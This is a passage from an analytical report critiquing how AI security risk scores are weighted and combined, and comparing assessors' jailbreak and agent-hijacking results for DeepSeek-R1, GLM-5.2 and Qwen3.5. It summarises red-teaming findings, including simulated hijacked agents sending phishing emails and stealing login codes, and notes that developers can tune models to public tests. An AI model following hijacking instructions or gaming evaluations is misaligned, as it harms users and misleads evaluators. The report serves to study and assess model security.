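AppSOC calls the total "weighted" but does not give the weights. If it is an ordinary weighted average, then:

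total = 9.8a + 9.0b + 6.7c + 3.4d

Here a, b, c and d are the weights for security, compliance, operations and adoption, and they add up to 1. Equal weights would give 7.2, which rules them out. Many other combinations give 8.3 after rounding. The table shows three of them and how changing one component would affect the total.

| Weights (security / compliance / operational / adoption) | Total | If security were a perfect 0 | If compliance were 3.0 |
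|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 55 / 15 / 15 / 15 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 0 / 70 / 30 / 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

With weights of 40/30/20/10, a model that passed every security test would still get a risk score of 4.4. Lowering compliance alone from 9.0 to 3.0, perhaps because another company in another country had published the same model, would reduce the total from 8.3 to 6.5. With weights of 55/15/15/15, the same change would reduce the total by only half as much. A buyer who sees only the 8.3 can't tell which weights were used.

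The last row fits the published numbers as well as the others do, although a security company is very unlikely to have given its security tests no weight. Any security weight from zero to about 77% can produce 8.3 with some combination of the other weights.

Popularity can also offset poor test results. Under the 40/30/20/10 weights, reducing the adoption risk from 3.4 to zero would lower the total by 0.34. DeepSeek would have to cut its security risk from 9.8 to 8.95 to get the same reduction, which is surely harder than attracting more downloads.

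### Weights taken from a ranking

The formulas behind Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* are public, so an outsider can check what they do. Enkrypt, a security company, tests models for bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). Each test produces an ASR. The plain average of the five is what Enkrypt AI calls the "NIST Risk Score", after NIST's categories of risk. A second formula turns this average, R, into a rating from 5 (safe) to 0 (risky):

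rating = 5 − R / 12.5

An average of 25% gives a rating of 3, and an average of 62.5% gives zero. The five rates could in principle average more than 62.5%, which would make the rating negative, but Enkrypt AI gives 62.5 as the top of the range.

The leaderboard also has an "OWASP Score", which uses weights. OWASP is a non-profit organisation best known for its top-ten lists of software risks, and its 2025 list for language models starts with prompt injection and ends with "unbounded consumption", or runaway use of computing resources. Enkrypt AI gives the first risk a weight of 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1. It then decides which risks each test corresponds to and adds up their weights:

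- Insecure code gets 18, from prompt injection (10), improper handling of output (6) and misinformation (2).
- Bias gets 17, from prompt injection (10) and poisoning of data or models (7).
- Harmful content, toxicity and CBRN get 10 each, from prompt injection alone.

A model's answers about CBRN topics such as nerve gas count for 10 of the 65 parts of the risk score, and its biased answers count for 17. Bias counts for more because it fits under two of OWASP's headings and CBRN fits under only one, and Enkrypt AI never compared the harm from the two.

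A ranking also contains no distances. OWASP put prompt injection first and unbounded consumption tenth, but that doesn't make the first risk ten times as important. Someone could just as reasonably divide 1 by each risk's rank, which gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Here are two imaginary models that fail 10% of the time on four tests and do much worse on the fifth:

| Formula | Model A: bias 50%, rest 10% | Model B: CBRN 70%, rest 10% | Riskier model |
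|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 18.0 | 22.0 | B |
| Enkrypt's OWASP weights | 20.5 | 19.2 | A |
| One divided by rank | 19.0 | 20.8 | B |

Enkrypt's two scores would differ on which model is riskier, and so would the two sets of weights derived from the same OWASP ranking. The test results can't settle this, so a buyer has to decide whether biased answers or weapons advice would do more damage in the planned application.

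The leaderboard also divides a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by its risk score. A model with 90% on MMLU and a risk of 30 has a ratio of 3, as does a model with 60% and a risk of 20. The ratio may help someone find the most useful model at a tolerable risk, but it is misleading for judging misuse. A higher MMLU score improves the ratio, even though a more capable model can give an attacker better help each time an attack succeeds.

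### Likelihood multiplied by impact

Snyk's *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (2026) announces a score that puts the damage into the formula. Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, had published a prototype in May 2025 with equal weights for all its inputs, as Snyk Labs' *What’s Your Model Hiding?* (2025) explains. The new score, due at the end of August 2026, runs from 0 to 1,000, with lower numbers better:

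score = likelihood × impact

Likelihood is the attack success rate (ASR) in Snyk's tests, and impact is the damage a successful attack would do. An attack that never works or does no harm adds nothing to the score. Snyk considers it an advantage that the score gives less weight to catastrophic attacks that rarely succeed and to attacks that often succeed but do little harm.

This can make very different dangers look the same. Suppose impact also runs from 0 to 1,000. An attack with a 2% success rate and an impact of 1,000 scores 20, and so does an attack with a 40% success rate and an impact of 50. The first might wipe out a company's records, while the second might get a chatbot to swear. The company would want a backup to protect against the first and perhaps a word filter for the second.

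The tie also depends on using an ASR as the likelihood. If the likelihood were instead the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, the scores would be about 870 and 50.

Snyk's announcement does not include the impact values, but a picture in it shows a dashboard where "data file destruction" has a score of 760 and "medium" potential impact. If the score is the success rate multiplied by the impact, the impact must be at least 760 out of 1,000, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. "Medium" may be surprisingly high on Snyk's scale, the formula may have another step, or the picture may be only an illustration.

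Snyk runs every attack against a model whose system prompt already contains instructions to resist manipulation, reasoning that a company would use something similar. This makes the score more realistic for a company that does. But someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it can delete those instructions, so the score would understate what that person could achieve.

Snyk argues that the same model poses different risks in a coding agent, a customer chatbot and an assistant with access to email. It writes in its announcement that "A risk score that doesn't reflect deployment context isn't a risk score." By that standard, a total calculated from industry averages would not qualify. Snyk also lets customers see a separate score for each attacker's goal, such as extracting personal data, and separates direct attacks from instructions hidden in documents. These narrower scores are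 easier to act on, provided the buyer compares scores of the same kind. The announcement's examples, 397 for GPT-3.5 on unsafe content and 317 for GPT-4 on bias and fairness, do not show which model is safer because they measure different risks.

### A grade whose formula changed

RiskRubric, from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, gives models a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and a grade from A to F. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) described a launch with more than 40 models, each tested with over 1,000 prompts for reliability and over 200 attack prompts. The grade also reflected reviewers' work on documentation and analysis of other risk indicators.

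The score combines six "pillars", and the Alliance changed both the pillars and their weights in 2026. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) lists the weights. The last column below contains scores for an imaginary model.

| Pillar | Original weight | 2026 weight | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 60 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 85 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 80 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 80 |
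| Safety | 15% | 16% | 70 |
| Reputation | 5% | none | 95 |
| Excessive agency | none | 16% | 50 |

The imaginary model gets 77.3 under the original weights and 71.2 under the new ones. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) suggests 75 as a possible minimum for buying or deploying a model, so a company that followed the suggestion would accept this model before the weights changed and reject it afterward. The model would need at least 74 on the new pillar to still meet that minimum. A model near the boundary between two letter grades could change grade in the same way.

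The new formula may well be better. The excessive agency pillar measures whether a system stays within its assigned task, which matters more as companies connect models to tools. Catteddu says the Alliance dropped reputation because it "conflated vendor track record with model behavior". A similar objection could apply to using download counts in a risk score. The new method also adjusts the weights for models, agents and MCP servers, which are programs that connect models to tools and data.

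John Carberry of the security company Xcape told ReversingLabs that tracking a model's scores over time could show whether a new version had introduced vulnerabilities. This works only if both versions were given the same tests and scored with the same formula. The 2026 rules require every scanner to declare which version of the method it uses, which helps buyers tell when the method has changed.

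According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), the scores depend on impact, likelihood and attack success rates. Listing likelihood and success rates separately is better than treating them as the same thing, but it leaves the Alliance with the harder job of estimating how often attacks will happen.

Several companies will supply results under the new method, starting with Deloitte Italy, Tumeryk and PointGuard AI, which was called AppSOC until April 2025 (PointGuard AI, 2025). PointGuard AI says it helped write the indicators for MCP servers and plans to contribute data mainly on those. Its participation doesn't mean that the formula behind the 8.3 has become part of RiskRubric.

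Catteddu calls the three partners independent. They are separate organisations, but according to *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026), Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the paper that set out the new version and helped develop its scoring. Companies often help write the standards they will work under, and they know the subject. Still, buyers should not assume that each scanner uses its own method.

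The same caution applies to RiskRubric's new "confidence index", which depends on how many scanners contributed to a score. Three scanners that use similar prompts and judges could all make the same mistake and still produce a higher index than one careful scanner. A measure of how much the scanners' results differ would be more informative.

### Scores for one flaw at a time

A risk score out of 10 can be misleading because it resembles a CVSS score, which security teams use to rate a single software vulnerability and not a whole product. The labels can match too. In the latest version of CVSS, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 counts as "High", according to NVD's table of ratings, and Dark Reading reported the same label for R1's 8.3. If a program had one flaw rated 9.8 and ten rated 2.0, the average would be only 2.7, but the first flaw would still need to be fixed promptly.

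CVSS is even more specific. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) allows one vulnerability to have several base scores if it affects several product versions or operating systems. An equivalent for DeepSeek-R1 would be to score each distilled model separately.

FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish its vector, a short string that records every choice behind the number. "AV:N" means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and "AV:P" means that the attacker needs physical access. An analyst who disagrees with one choice can change it and recalculate the score, which isn't possible with a total whose weights are secret.

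FIRST, which makes CVSS, based the scores in version 4.0 on expert comparisons instead of chosen weights. There were about 15 million possible combinations of values, so FIRST sorted them into 270 groups and repeatedly asked experts which of two groups was more severe. It then ranked the groups with Elo, the method used to rank chess players from their game results. Five people marked where they thought "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Critical" should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. Finally, it spread the groups over the scores available in each band and added small adjustments so that any change in a value would change the score.

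The numbers come from expert judgement and have no connection to money lost or attacks observed. FIRST considers a CVSS score "much closer" to risk when it also includes current threats and the organisation's circumstances.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to agents. It uses a technical flaw's CVSS score as a floor and adds an amount for what the agent can do. Assessors rate ten characteristics, including the agent's autonomy, its access to tools and its ability to change its own code, as 0, 0.5 or 1. An agent that acts in important systems without approval gets 1 for autonomy, but the same model gets 0 if a person has to approve every action. Spektion, a security company, says the formula also adjusts for threats and protective measures, and that AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

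AIVSS therefore includes the buyer's system in the calculation, whereas AppSOC used averages. But its three-point scale is crude. Under persistence, an agent that remembers only the current session gets 0.5, and one with long-term memory gets 1. Long-term memory is clearly more dangerous, but there is no evidence that it is exactly twice as dangerous.

### What is lost in the combined number

Most of these scales are ordinal, meaning that they put scores in order without fixing the distances between them. A reader can safely treat a security score of 9.8 as worse than one of 6.7. Averaging it with other scores requires assuming that a step from 6 to 7 means as much as a step from 9 to 10, and that a point of compliance risk is worth a fixed number of points of security risk. Even in CVSS, a tenth of a point can stand for a larger difference in one severity band than in another, because FIRST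 fitted a different number of groups into each band.

Averaging related tests also counts the same behavior more than once. Jailbreaking, malware generation and toxicity scores all depend heavily on whether a model refuses, so a model with too little refusal training would do badly on all three. Hugging Face reports that in the first RiskRubric results, models with better security scores almost always had better safety scores too, and it took this as a sign that stronger security reduces harm. Another likely reason is that both pillars measured resistance to hostile prompts. Together they had 40% of the original weight, so training that raised both by 10 points would have added four points to the total. A designer might have good reasons to give refusals 40% of the weight, but should choose that figure deliberately.

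Improving a model's score on one pillar can lower its score on another. Hugging Face found that stricter protections often made models less transparent, for instance when they refused without an explanation. Such a model could gain on security, lose on transparency and end up with the same total, even though its users would notice the difference.

None of the totals described here has a margin of error. Enkrypt AI criticised a rival leaderboard for leaving out confidence intervals, because without them small differences in rank might be noise, but its own formulas don't include them either. For the DeepSeek-R1 score, sampling error was probably the smallest problem. If the 6,400 tests were spread evenly over nine categories, each would have about 711, and a failure rate of 91% would be uncertain by about two percentage points either way. At a weight of 40%, that error would change the total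 by less than 0.1.

Judge errors could matter much more, and so could the weights. Even if each of the four components had to count for at least 10%, which would rule out the most extreme weightings, the total could be anything from 4.9, with most of the weight on adoption, to 8.8, with most of it on security. The method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place in "8.3".

Buyers would most like a link between the score and what they stand to lose. In its simplest form, the expected loss from one kind of attack is:

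expected yearly loss = attacks per year × chance of success × cost of a success

If a company's public chatbot faces 1,000 jailbreak attempts a year, and 91% succeed at a cost of $10 each in staff time and apologies, the company loses $9,100. Its email agent might face only 20 hijacking attempts a year, with 2% succeeding, but if each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $200,000. A score dominated by failure rates would direct attention to the chatbot. To compare the two risks correctly, a vendor would need to know how often people attack and how much a successful attack costs, and no test of the model can provide either number.

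Some scores in other fields have a measured connection to harm. SecurityScorecard, which grades companies on the security of their internet-facing systems, says that a company with an F is 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as one with an A. This is a vendor's figure, and the ratio alone doesn't show how likely a breach is or how much it would cost, but such evidence would still make a grade more useful. AppSOC, Enkrypt AI, Snyk and Catteddu give no comparable figure when explaining their scores. Collecting one for open-weight models would be hard because a victim often can't tell which model an attacker used or whether a company's chatbot runs on R1.

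### The case for a single number

A company can't commission a full investigation of every model its developers want to try. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, writes that developers are under constant pressure to add the latest models and tend to choose the most popular or powerful ones. A published grade gives the security team a starting point. Arnault Chazareix of the security company GitGuardian told ReversingLabs that most people were doing nothing at the time, and that RiskRubric was probably better than that.

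This is a good argument for sorting models by how soon they need a closer look, but a weaker one for approving them. In a comment under the Hugging Face post, its author said that several companies automatically fast-track models above a chosen score and send the rest for review. Under RiskRubric's original weights, a model with 90 on five pillars and only 20 on privacy would get 76 and pass a threshold of 75. Under the 2026 weights it would get 78.8, assuming that it also scored 90 on excessive agency. With either set of weights, a hospital using that threshold would fast-track a model that did very poorly at protecting personal data.

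The threshold of 75 would not have removed many models either. RiskRubric's scores ranged from 47 to 94 in September 2025, with a median of 81, so more than half the models scored above 75.

Setting a minimum for each pillar avoids the problem with the 20, and makes the overall letter grade mainly a guide to the pillar scores. Carberry suggested to ReversingLabs that a security team could refuse any model below a B on security and privacy. Reavis likewise expects security teams to look at the pillars and choose safeguards for specific weaknesses, such as extra input checks for a model that is easy to manipulate.

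In RiskRubric's defense, Reavis also says that security teams can review the exact transcripts in which a model ignored its restrictions, which would let them catch a judge's false alarms. At launch, however, Sima wrote that the core ratings were free, detailed test logs would follow in the coming months, and the full data would be reserved for enterprise users. A smaller company may therefore have to accept the grade without being able to check the evidence.

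Grades also go out of date, and developers can tune a model to a public test. Gal Moyal of Noma Security, which built RiskRubric's first scanner, told ReversingLabs that the system rescanned models when a new version appeared and re-evaluated all models monthly. To counter this tuning, Moyal said, the scanner generates thousands of attack prompts per model using varied techniques. Varied prompts are harder to memorise than a fixed list, though a developer could still train against the techniques.

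Component scores have one more use, because a buyer can recalculate the total with different weights. Consider a company whose lawyers have already approved DeepSeek-R1 and who sees no value in counting downloads. It could ignore compliance and adoption and give security twice the weight of operations:

(2 × 9.8 + 6.7) / 3 = 8.8

The published 8.3 is slightly too low for this company because R1's popularity lowered the score. The company should also replace the 6.7, which assumes an average company's network exposure, with an estimate for the machine that will run the model.

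## Whether different assessors agree about the same model

Reweighting a risk score doesn't help much if another assessor would have measured different component scores. DeepSeek-R1 is a good model for checking this because many organisations tested it in 2025. Those that tried jailbreaks all found that many worked, but the failure rates ranged from 37% to 100%, and the assessors didn't always agree on which other models were safer.

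### Nine results for DeepSeek-R1

The table below combines tests from earlier sections with four others. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* both compare R1 with American models. F5's *CASI Leaderboard* (2025) ranks models by a security score out of 100. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) presents a test by the security company Qualys, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* gives the details. Where an assessor ran several kinds of test, the table shows the one closest to jailbreaking.

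| Assessor | Version and hosting | Prompts | What counted as a failure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | 50 HarmBench tasks, with an automatic search for jailbreaks | Harmful content, with some checking by people | o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 | 100% |
| AppSOC | Unspecified version | About 6,400 tests across all categories | Harmful or restricted content | – | 91% |
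| Bachwani at Qualys | Distilled 8B version | 885 attempts, 18 types of jailbreak | Harmful or restricted content | – | 58% |
| Enkrypt AI | "DeepSeek-R1", hosting not stated | Story prompts and adaptive prompts, number not stated | Hateful, sexual, criminal or self-harm content | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | 45% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Full R1 | Jailbreak prompts | Answer that GPT-4o graded unsafe | Distilled 70B version, Llama 3.3 | 67% |
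| Jiang and colleagues | Full R1 | 250 jailbreak prompts | Reply that Llama Guard graded unsafe | Six distilled versions | 37% |
| China Unicom | R1 | Risky questions in Chinese, no jailbreaks | Harm, narrowly defined | – | 0% |
| F5 | R1, from Hugging Face | Its own attack library | A weighted score, higher is safer | 11 models, then 13 | 74.3, then 52.9 a month later |
| NIST | R1-0528, run locally | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Responding to the request | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 94% |

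These results cover more than one model. Bachwani introduced the Qualys test as an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model", but the 58% comes from a distilled version about one-eightieth the size of R1. Jiang and colleagues also tested that version and found that 51% of its replies to jailbreak prompts were unsafe. The two teams worked separately and got similar figures, though that may be partly luck. On the full R1, Jiang and colleagues got 37% while Zhou and colleagues got 67%.

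### Enkrypt AI's five tests

Enkrypt AI published its report in January 2025, within weeks of R1's release. The company ran five kinds of test and gave R1's failure rates, but for the other models it mostly gave only ratios. An 11 in the table means that R1 failed 11 times as often as the other model.

| Test | What the prompts asked for | R1 | Ratio to o1 | Ratio to GPT-4o | Ratio to Claude 3 Opus |
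|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Matching qualities or jobs to people from different groups | 83% | About 1 | About 1 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Malicious software | 78% | 4.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Harmful content | Crime, hate speech, self-harm or sexual content | 45% | 11 | 2.5 | 6 |
| CBRN | Graduate-level chemistry, biology and cybersecurity | 13% | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Toxicity | Completing offensive sentences | 6.68% | 2.5 | 4.5 | Opus almost never failed |

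Enkrypt AI rated the risk "HIGH" in all five categories, even though the failure rates were as far apart as 6.68% and 83%. The toxicity rating makes more sense as a comparison with other models, because R1 was in the worst fifth of more than 100. The report doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for any of these figures.

It does include a sample reply for each test, and some of them are not obviously failures. When asked for a blog about persuasion in terrorist recruitment, R1 wrote an article subtitled "Understanding and Countering the Tactics". The insecure-code sample is a program that stays in a computer's memory after it finishes, an ordinary technique in the days of DOS. The CBRN sample explains how mustard gas damages DNA but not how to make the gas. If these samples are typical, the failure rates include many answers of little use to an attacker.

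The bias sample is more convincing. R1 had to invent profiles for two 40-year-old job applicants, Kristen Baker and Maria Rodriguez, and only their names could have suggested a difference between them. R1 gave Baker an MBA and Rodriguez a high-school diploma, then recommended Baker for the executive job and Rodriguez for the menial one.

### CAISI's comparison with American models

In September 2025, CAISI tested R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the later V3.1. According to NIST, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three. It responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

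The gap was also large when attackers tried to hijack agents. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that in one of these tests the original R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, while the American models did so in 4%.

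Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. Filters on those two models' services may therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. If the 8% is a simple average of all four models, gpt-oss failed at most 32% of the time, still far below 94%.

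CAISI's choice of American models for comparison also mattered. As Futurism noted, Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, so a comparison with Llama would have given little reason to describe weak refusals as a problem specific to Chinese models.

### Where the assessors agree

Every assessor that compared R1 with closed models found R1 easier to manipulate into producing harmful content than the most secure of those models. Cisco, Enkrypt AI, F5 and CAISI used different prompts and scoring rules, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain this. F5 and NIST also indicate that R1-0528 was somewhat more secure than the original. F5 reported that the model's score rose by more than four points after the update.

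The size of the gap is much less certain. Cisco found a failure rate of 100% for R1 and 26% for o1-preview, a ratio of 3.8. Enkrypt AI found a ratio of 11 between R1 and the full o1 model, which implies a rate of about 4% for o1. Enkrypt AI's ratio is nearly three times Cisco's, but its gap in percentage points is smaller, at 41 compared with 74. With o1-preview failing 26% of the time, Cisco could not have found a ratio above 3.8, because no model can fail more than 100% of the time. A buyer should therefore ask for both failure rates, not just the ratio.

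Cisco's and F5's rankings agree only in part. Cisco compared R1 with five other models, which ITPro lists. All five showed at least partial resistance, according to Fortune (2025), so R1 came last. Four of the five also appear in F5's March 2025 table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 again did better than R1, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 27.4, far below R1's 52.9.

The overall verdicts differ too. AppSOC's co-founder said companies should block R1 for any business use, while Enkrypt AI thought it might suit "narrowly scoped applications" with safeguards. The two firms also examined different dangers. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) lists invented facts and data privacy as "Not Tested", although AppSOC tested for both. It also marks R1 as "Highly Vulnerable" on environmental impact, which none of the five tests measured.

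### How F5 builds its two scores

F5, a US company that sells software for running and protecting applications, acquired the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) when it bought the security company CalypsoAI in 2025. The index runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a plain attack success rate treats breaking a bicycle lock like stealing nuclear launch codes. CASI therefore takes account of three things:

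- *Severity* is the harm that a successful attack could do. Revealing a password counts for more than answering a trivial question.
- *Complexity* is how sophisticated the attack has to be. A model that gives in to a simple request gets a lower score than one that needs an elaborate trick.
- *The defensive breaking point* is the easiest successful route, measured by the least computing power that an attacker needs.

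The company's second measure, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), also runs from 0 to 100. Software agents attack the model over several steps, learning from failed attempts, and may target hidden instructions or stored documents. The score depends on how ingenious the attacker has to be, how long the defence lasts and whether a failed attack reveals anything useful for the next one.

F5 Labs, the company's research team, publishes the scores and says it weights and combines the test outcomes, but it does not give the weights. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate either score from the results of individual attacks.

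A model's ARS and CASI scores can differ widely. In July 2026, F5 Labs reported an ARS of 91.04 and a CASI of 58 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The gap was even wider for two larger Qwen3.5 models. F5 Labs takes this as a sign that a model can resist long attacks while remaining vulnerable to common jailbreaks.

That is possible, but the CASI scores had also changed a great deal since F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) reported on the same models in May:

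| Model | CASI, May 2026 | CASI, July 2026 | ARS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.00 | 58 | 91.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.06 | 53 | 88.23 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 91.03 | 31 | 89.81 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.37 | 81.13 | – |

For the 27B and 122B models, the July ARS is within about a point of the May CASI. The July gap between the two measures is therefore about as large as the fall in CASI since May. A buyer who looked in May would have seen no conflict between them.

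### How stable the rankings are

A ranking can survive a change in scores if all the models move together. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if both lists have the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The first, third and fourth values below come from F5's published scores, and the second from Cisco's test of eight open-weight models, with an adjustment for one tie.

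| Lists compared | Models in both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CASI in February and March 2025 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn attacks | 8 | 0.62 |
| CASI and ARS in September 2025 | 9 | 0.33 |
| CASI in May and July 2026, for the Qwen3.5 models above | 4 | 0.20 |

R1 lost 21 points between February and March 2025 but stayed seventh of the 11 models. Most of the others dropped too, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell by 54 points. Someone who saw only R1's scores would have thought that something had gone badly wrong with R1.

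The lower correlations are less certain. Four models are too few for a reliable figure, and the September comparison includes only models that made the top ten on both lists, which tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, these results give little reason to expect models to rank in the same order under a different kind of attack. Conley and Chang likewise found that closed models ranked differently in single-turn and multi-turn tests. All of these comparisons are between tests from a single company. Two companies would usually also use different judges and hosting, so their rankings could easily agree even less.

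### Two views of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, CAISI described GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. In the same month, F5 gave GLM-5.2 a CASI of 46.58, far below the 81.13 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because CAISI's Chinese comparison models were DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and it did not test Qwen3.5. GLM-5.2 could be safer than both of those models and still be much less safe than Qwen3.5.

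The two assessors' results can be compared more directly using the DeepSeek models. F5 Labs (2026) ranked GLM-5.2 24th of 31 models on CASI in August, between DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 22nd place and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28th. CAISI's capability results are for V4 Pro. If CAISI used the same version in its security tests, it and F5 disagree about whether GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro is more secure, though the models are only two places apart on F5's list. Both assessors found GLM-5.2 less secure than the leading American models, at least against hijacking.

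The assessors differ more in how they describe the model's protections. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) used GLM-5.2 as its example of models with strong capabilities and "no guardrails". CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. The phrase "weak guardrails" would have been consistent with both sets of results.

F5's own scores for GLM-5.2 differ more than the two assessors' scores do. By August, its CASI had risen from 46.58 to 74.65. Other models' scores also rose, including Grok 4.3's, from 16.25 to 70.28. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) notes that providers can change a model's filters or instructions without changing its name. This could explain the change in a closed model such as Grok, but nobody can alter weights that a user has already downloaded. If F5 tested the same GLM-5.2 weights both times, the 28-point rise must have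 come from changes in the attacks, the scoring or the hosting.

F5's records have a similar problem. In July, F5 Labs announced that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest CASI score of any open-weight model to date, 83.68. Yet four Qwen3.5 models had scored higher in May. F5 may have recalculated the older scores, but it didn't say so in the announcement. Anyone who quotes a CASI score should therefore give the month.

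### Why the results differ

The published tests point to six causes of disagreement:

- *Version.* Even an assessor can mix up R1 and its distilled versions. F5's April 2025 table lists the distilled 70B model twice, with scores of 71.46 and 52.91. The accompanying notes show that the lower score belongs to the full R1.
- *Hosting.* CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through online services might give different results, especially for security. To check its installation, it reproduced the developer's scores on two science and mathematics tests. This was a sensible check of the model's abilities, but it couldn't show whether compression had changed its refusals.
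- *Prompts.* F5 replaced its attack prompts in August 2025 with 10,000 new ones written by AI agents, and the average CASI score fell by 12.5%. Enkrypt AI's five tests show an even larger effect, since the same model failed between 7% and 83% of the time depending on the subject.
- *Attack budget.* Cisco searched for a working jailbreak for each task, while Qualys reported the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The first method will normally give a higher rate on the same model.
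- *Judge.* Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o. That may explain some of the gap between 37% and 67%, but they also used different prompts.
- *Definition.* NIST gives the share of requests that R1-0528 responded to, while China Unicom counted only answers that met a much narrower definition of harm.

Two assessors could separate several of these causes by sharing their prompts and judges. They would run both sets of prompts on the same copy of the model, with the same attack budget, and have both judges grade all the replies. If the first assessor's prompts gave a failure rate of 80% with either judge and the second's gave 40%, the prompts would explain the disagreement. If instead each judge gave nearly the same rate for both sets of prompts, but one judge's rate was twice the other's, the judges would explain it, and people would need to grade a sample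 of the replies to find out which judge was right.

### Commercial incentives and more scanners

A security company attracts more attention with an alarming result than with a reassuring one. Enkrypt AI put the largest of its ratios in the headline of *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025). The article claims that R1 "drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations", but the sample in Enkrypt AI's own report is the piece about understanding and countering recruitment. The article also recommends guardrails and continuous monitoring, which the company sells.

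F5 sells repeated testing, so it has an interest in showing that security scores change often. When F5 (2026) relaunched its leaderboards, it promised monthly updates to help companies test their systems from pilot to production. Its advice to retest after every change is reasonable. But if scores change because F5 has changed its test, a customer could pay to investigate a model that has not changed.

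The results still have some value despite these incentives. F5's leaderboard placed R1 above Gemini 1.5 Pro, which a company that only wanted to alarm people about Chinese models would probably not have done. CAISI has a political interest in American models doing well, so its favourable findings about GLM-5.2 are more believable than praise from the model's developer. CAISI, academic researchers and vendors also agree about R1, which is more persuasive than agreement among vendors alone, because vendors all benefit from bad news.

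The Cloud Security Alliance plans to combine results from several scanners in RiskRubric. This should reduce the effect of one company's unusual prompts or faulty judge, but less so if the scanners make the same mistakes. If each scanner's score has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two scanners have a correlation of r, the typical error of an average of k scanners is:

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

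If each scanner had a typical error of 10 points and their errors were unrelated, the average of three scanners would have a typical error of 5.8 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, that figure would be 8.2 points, and adding more scanners could not reduce it below 7.1. Adding one scanner with a different kind of judge would then help more than adding several similar ones.

The Alliance could also publish each scanner's score beside the average. A buyer would then know whether a 75 came from scores of 74, 75 and 76 or from 50, 80 and 95. In the second case, the buyer should read the transcripts before trusting the average.

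Adding more scanners would not settle disagreements about what to measure. The Cloud Security Alliance sets the weighting and scoring rules for all of them, so they could agree closely on a model's grade even if those rules gave too little weight to the danger that matters most to a particular buyer. If most of them sold protection against the weaknesses they reported, they would also share a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Including a university or government laboratory would help offset that interest, provided it could publish its results even when they made a model look safe.

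## What changes after the model is downloaded and deployed

The assessments of DeepSeek-R1 would have described only the weights and settings tested even if they had all agreed. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually changes both. It may train the model on its own data or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, then add instructions, filters, documents and tools.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

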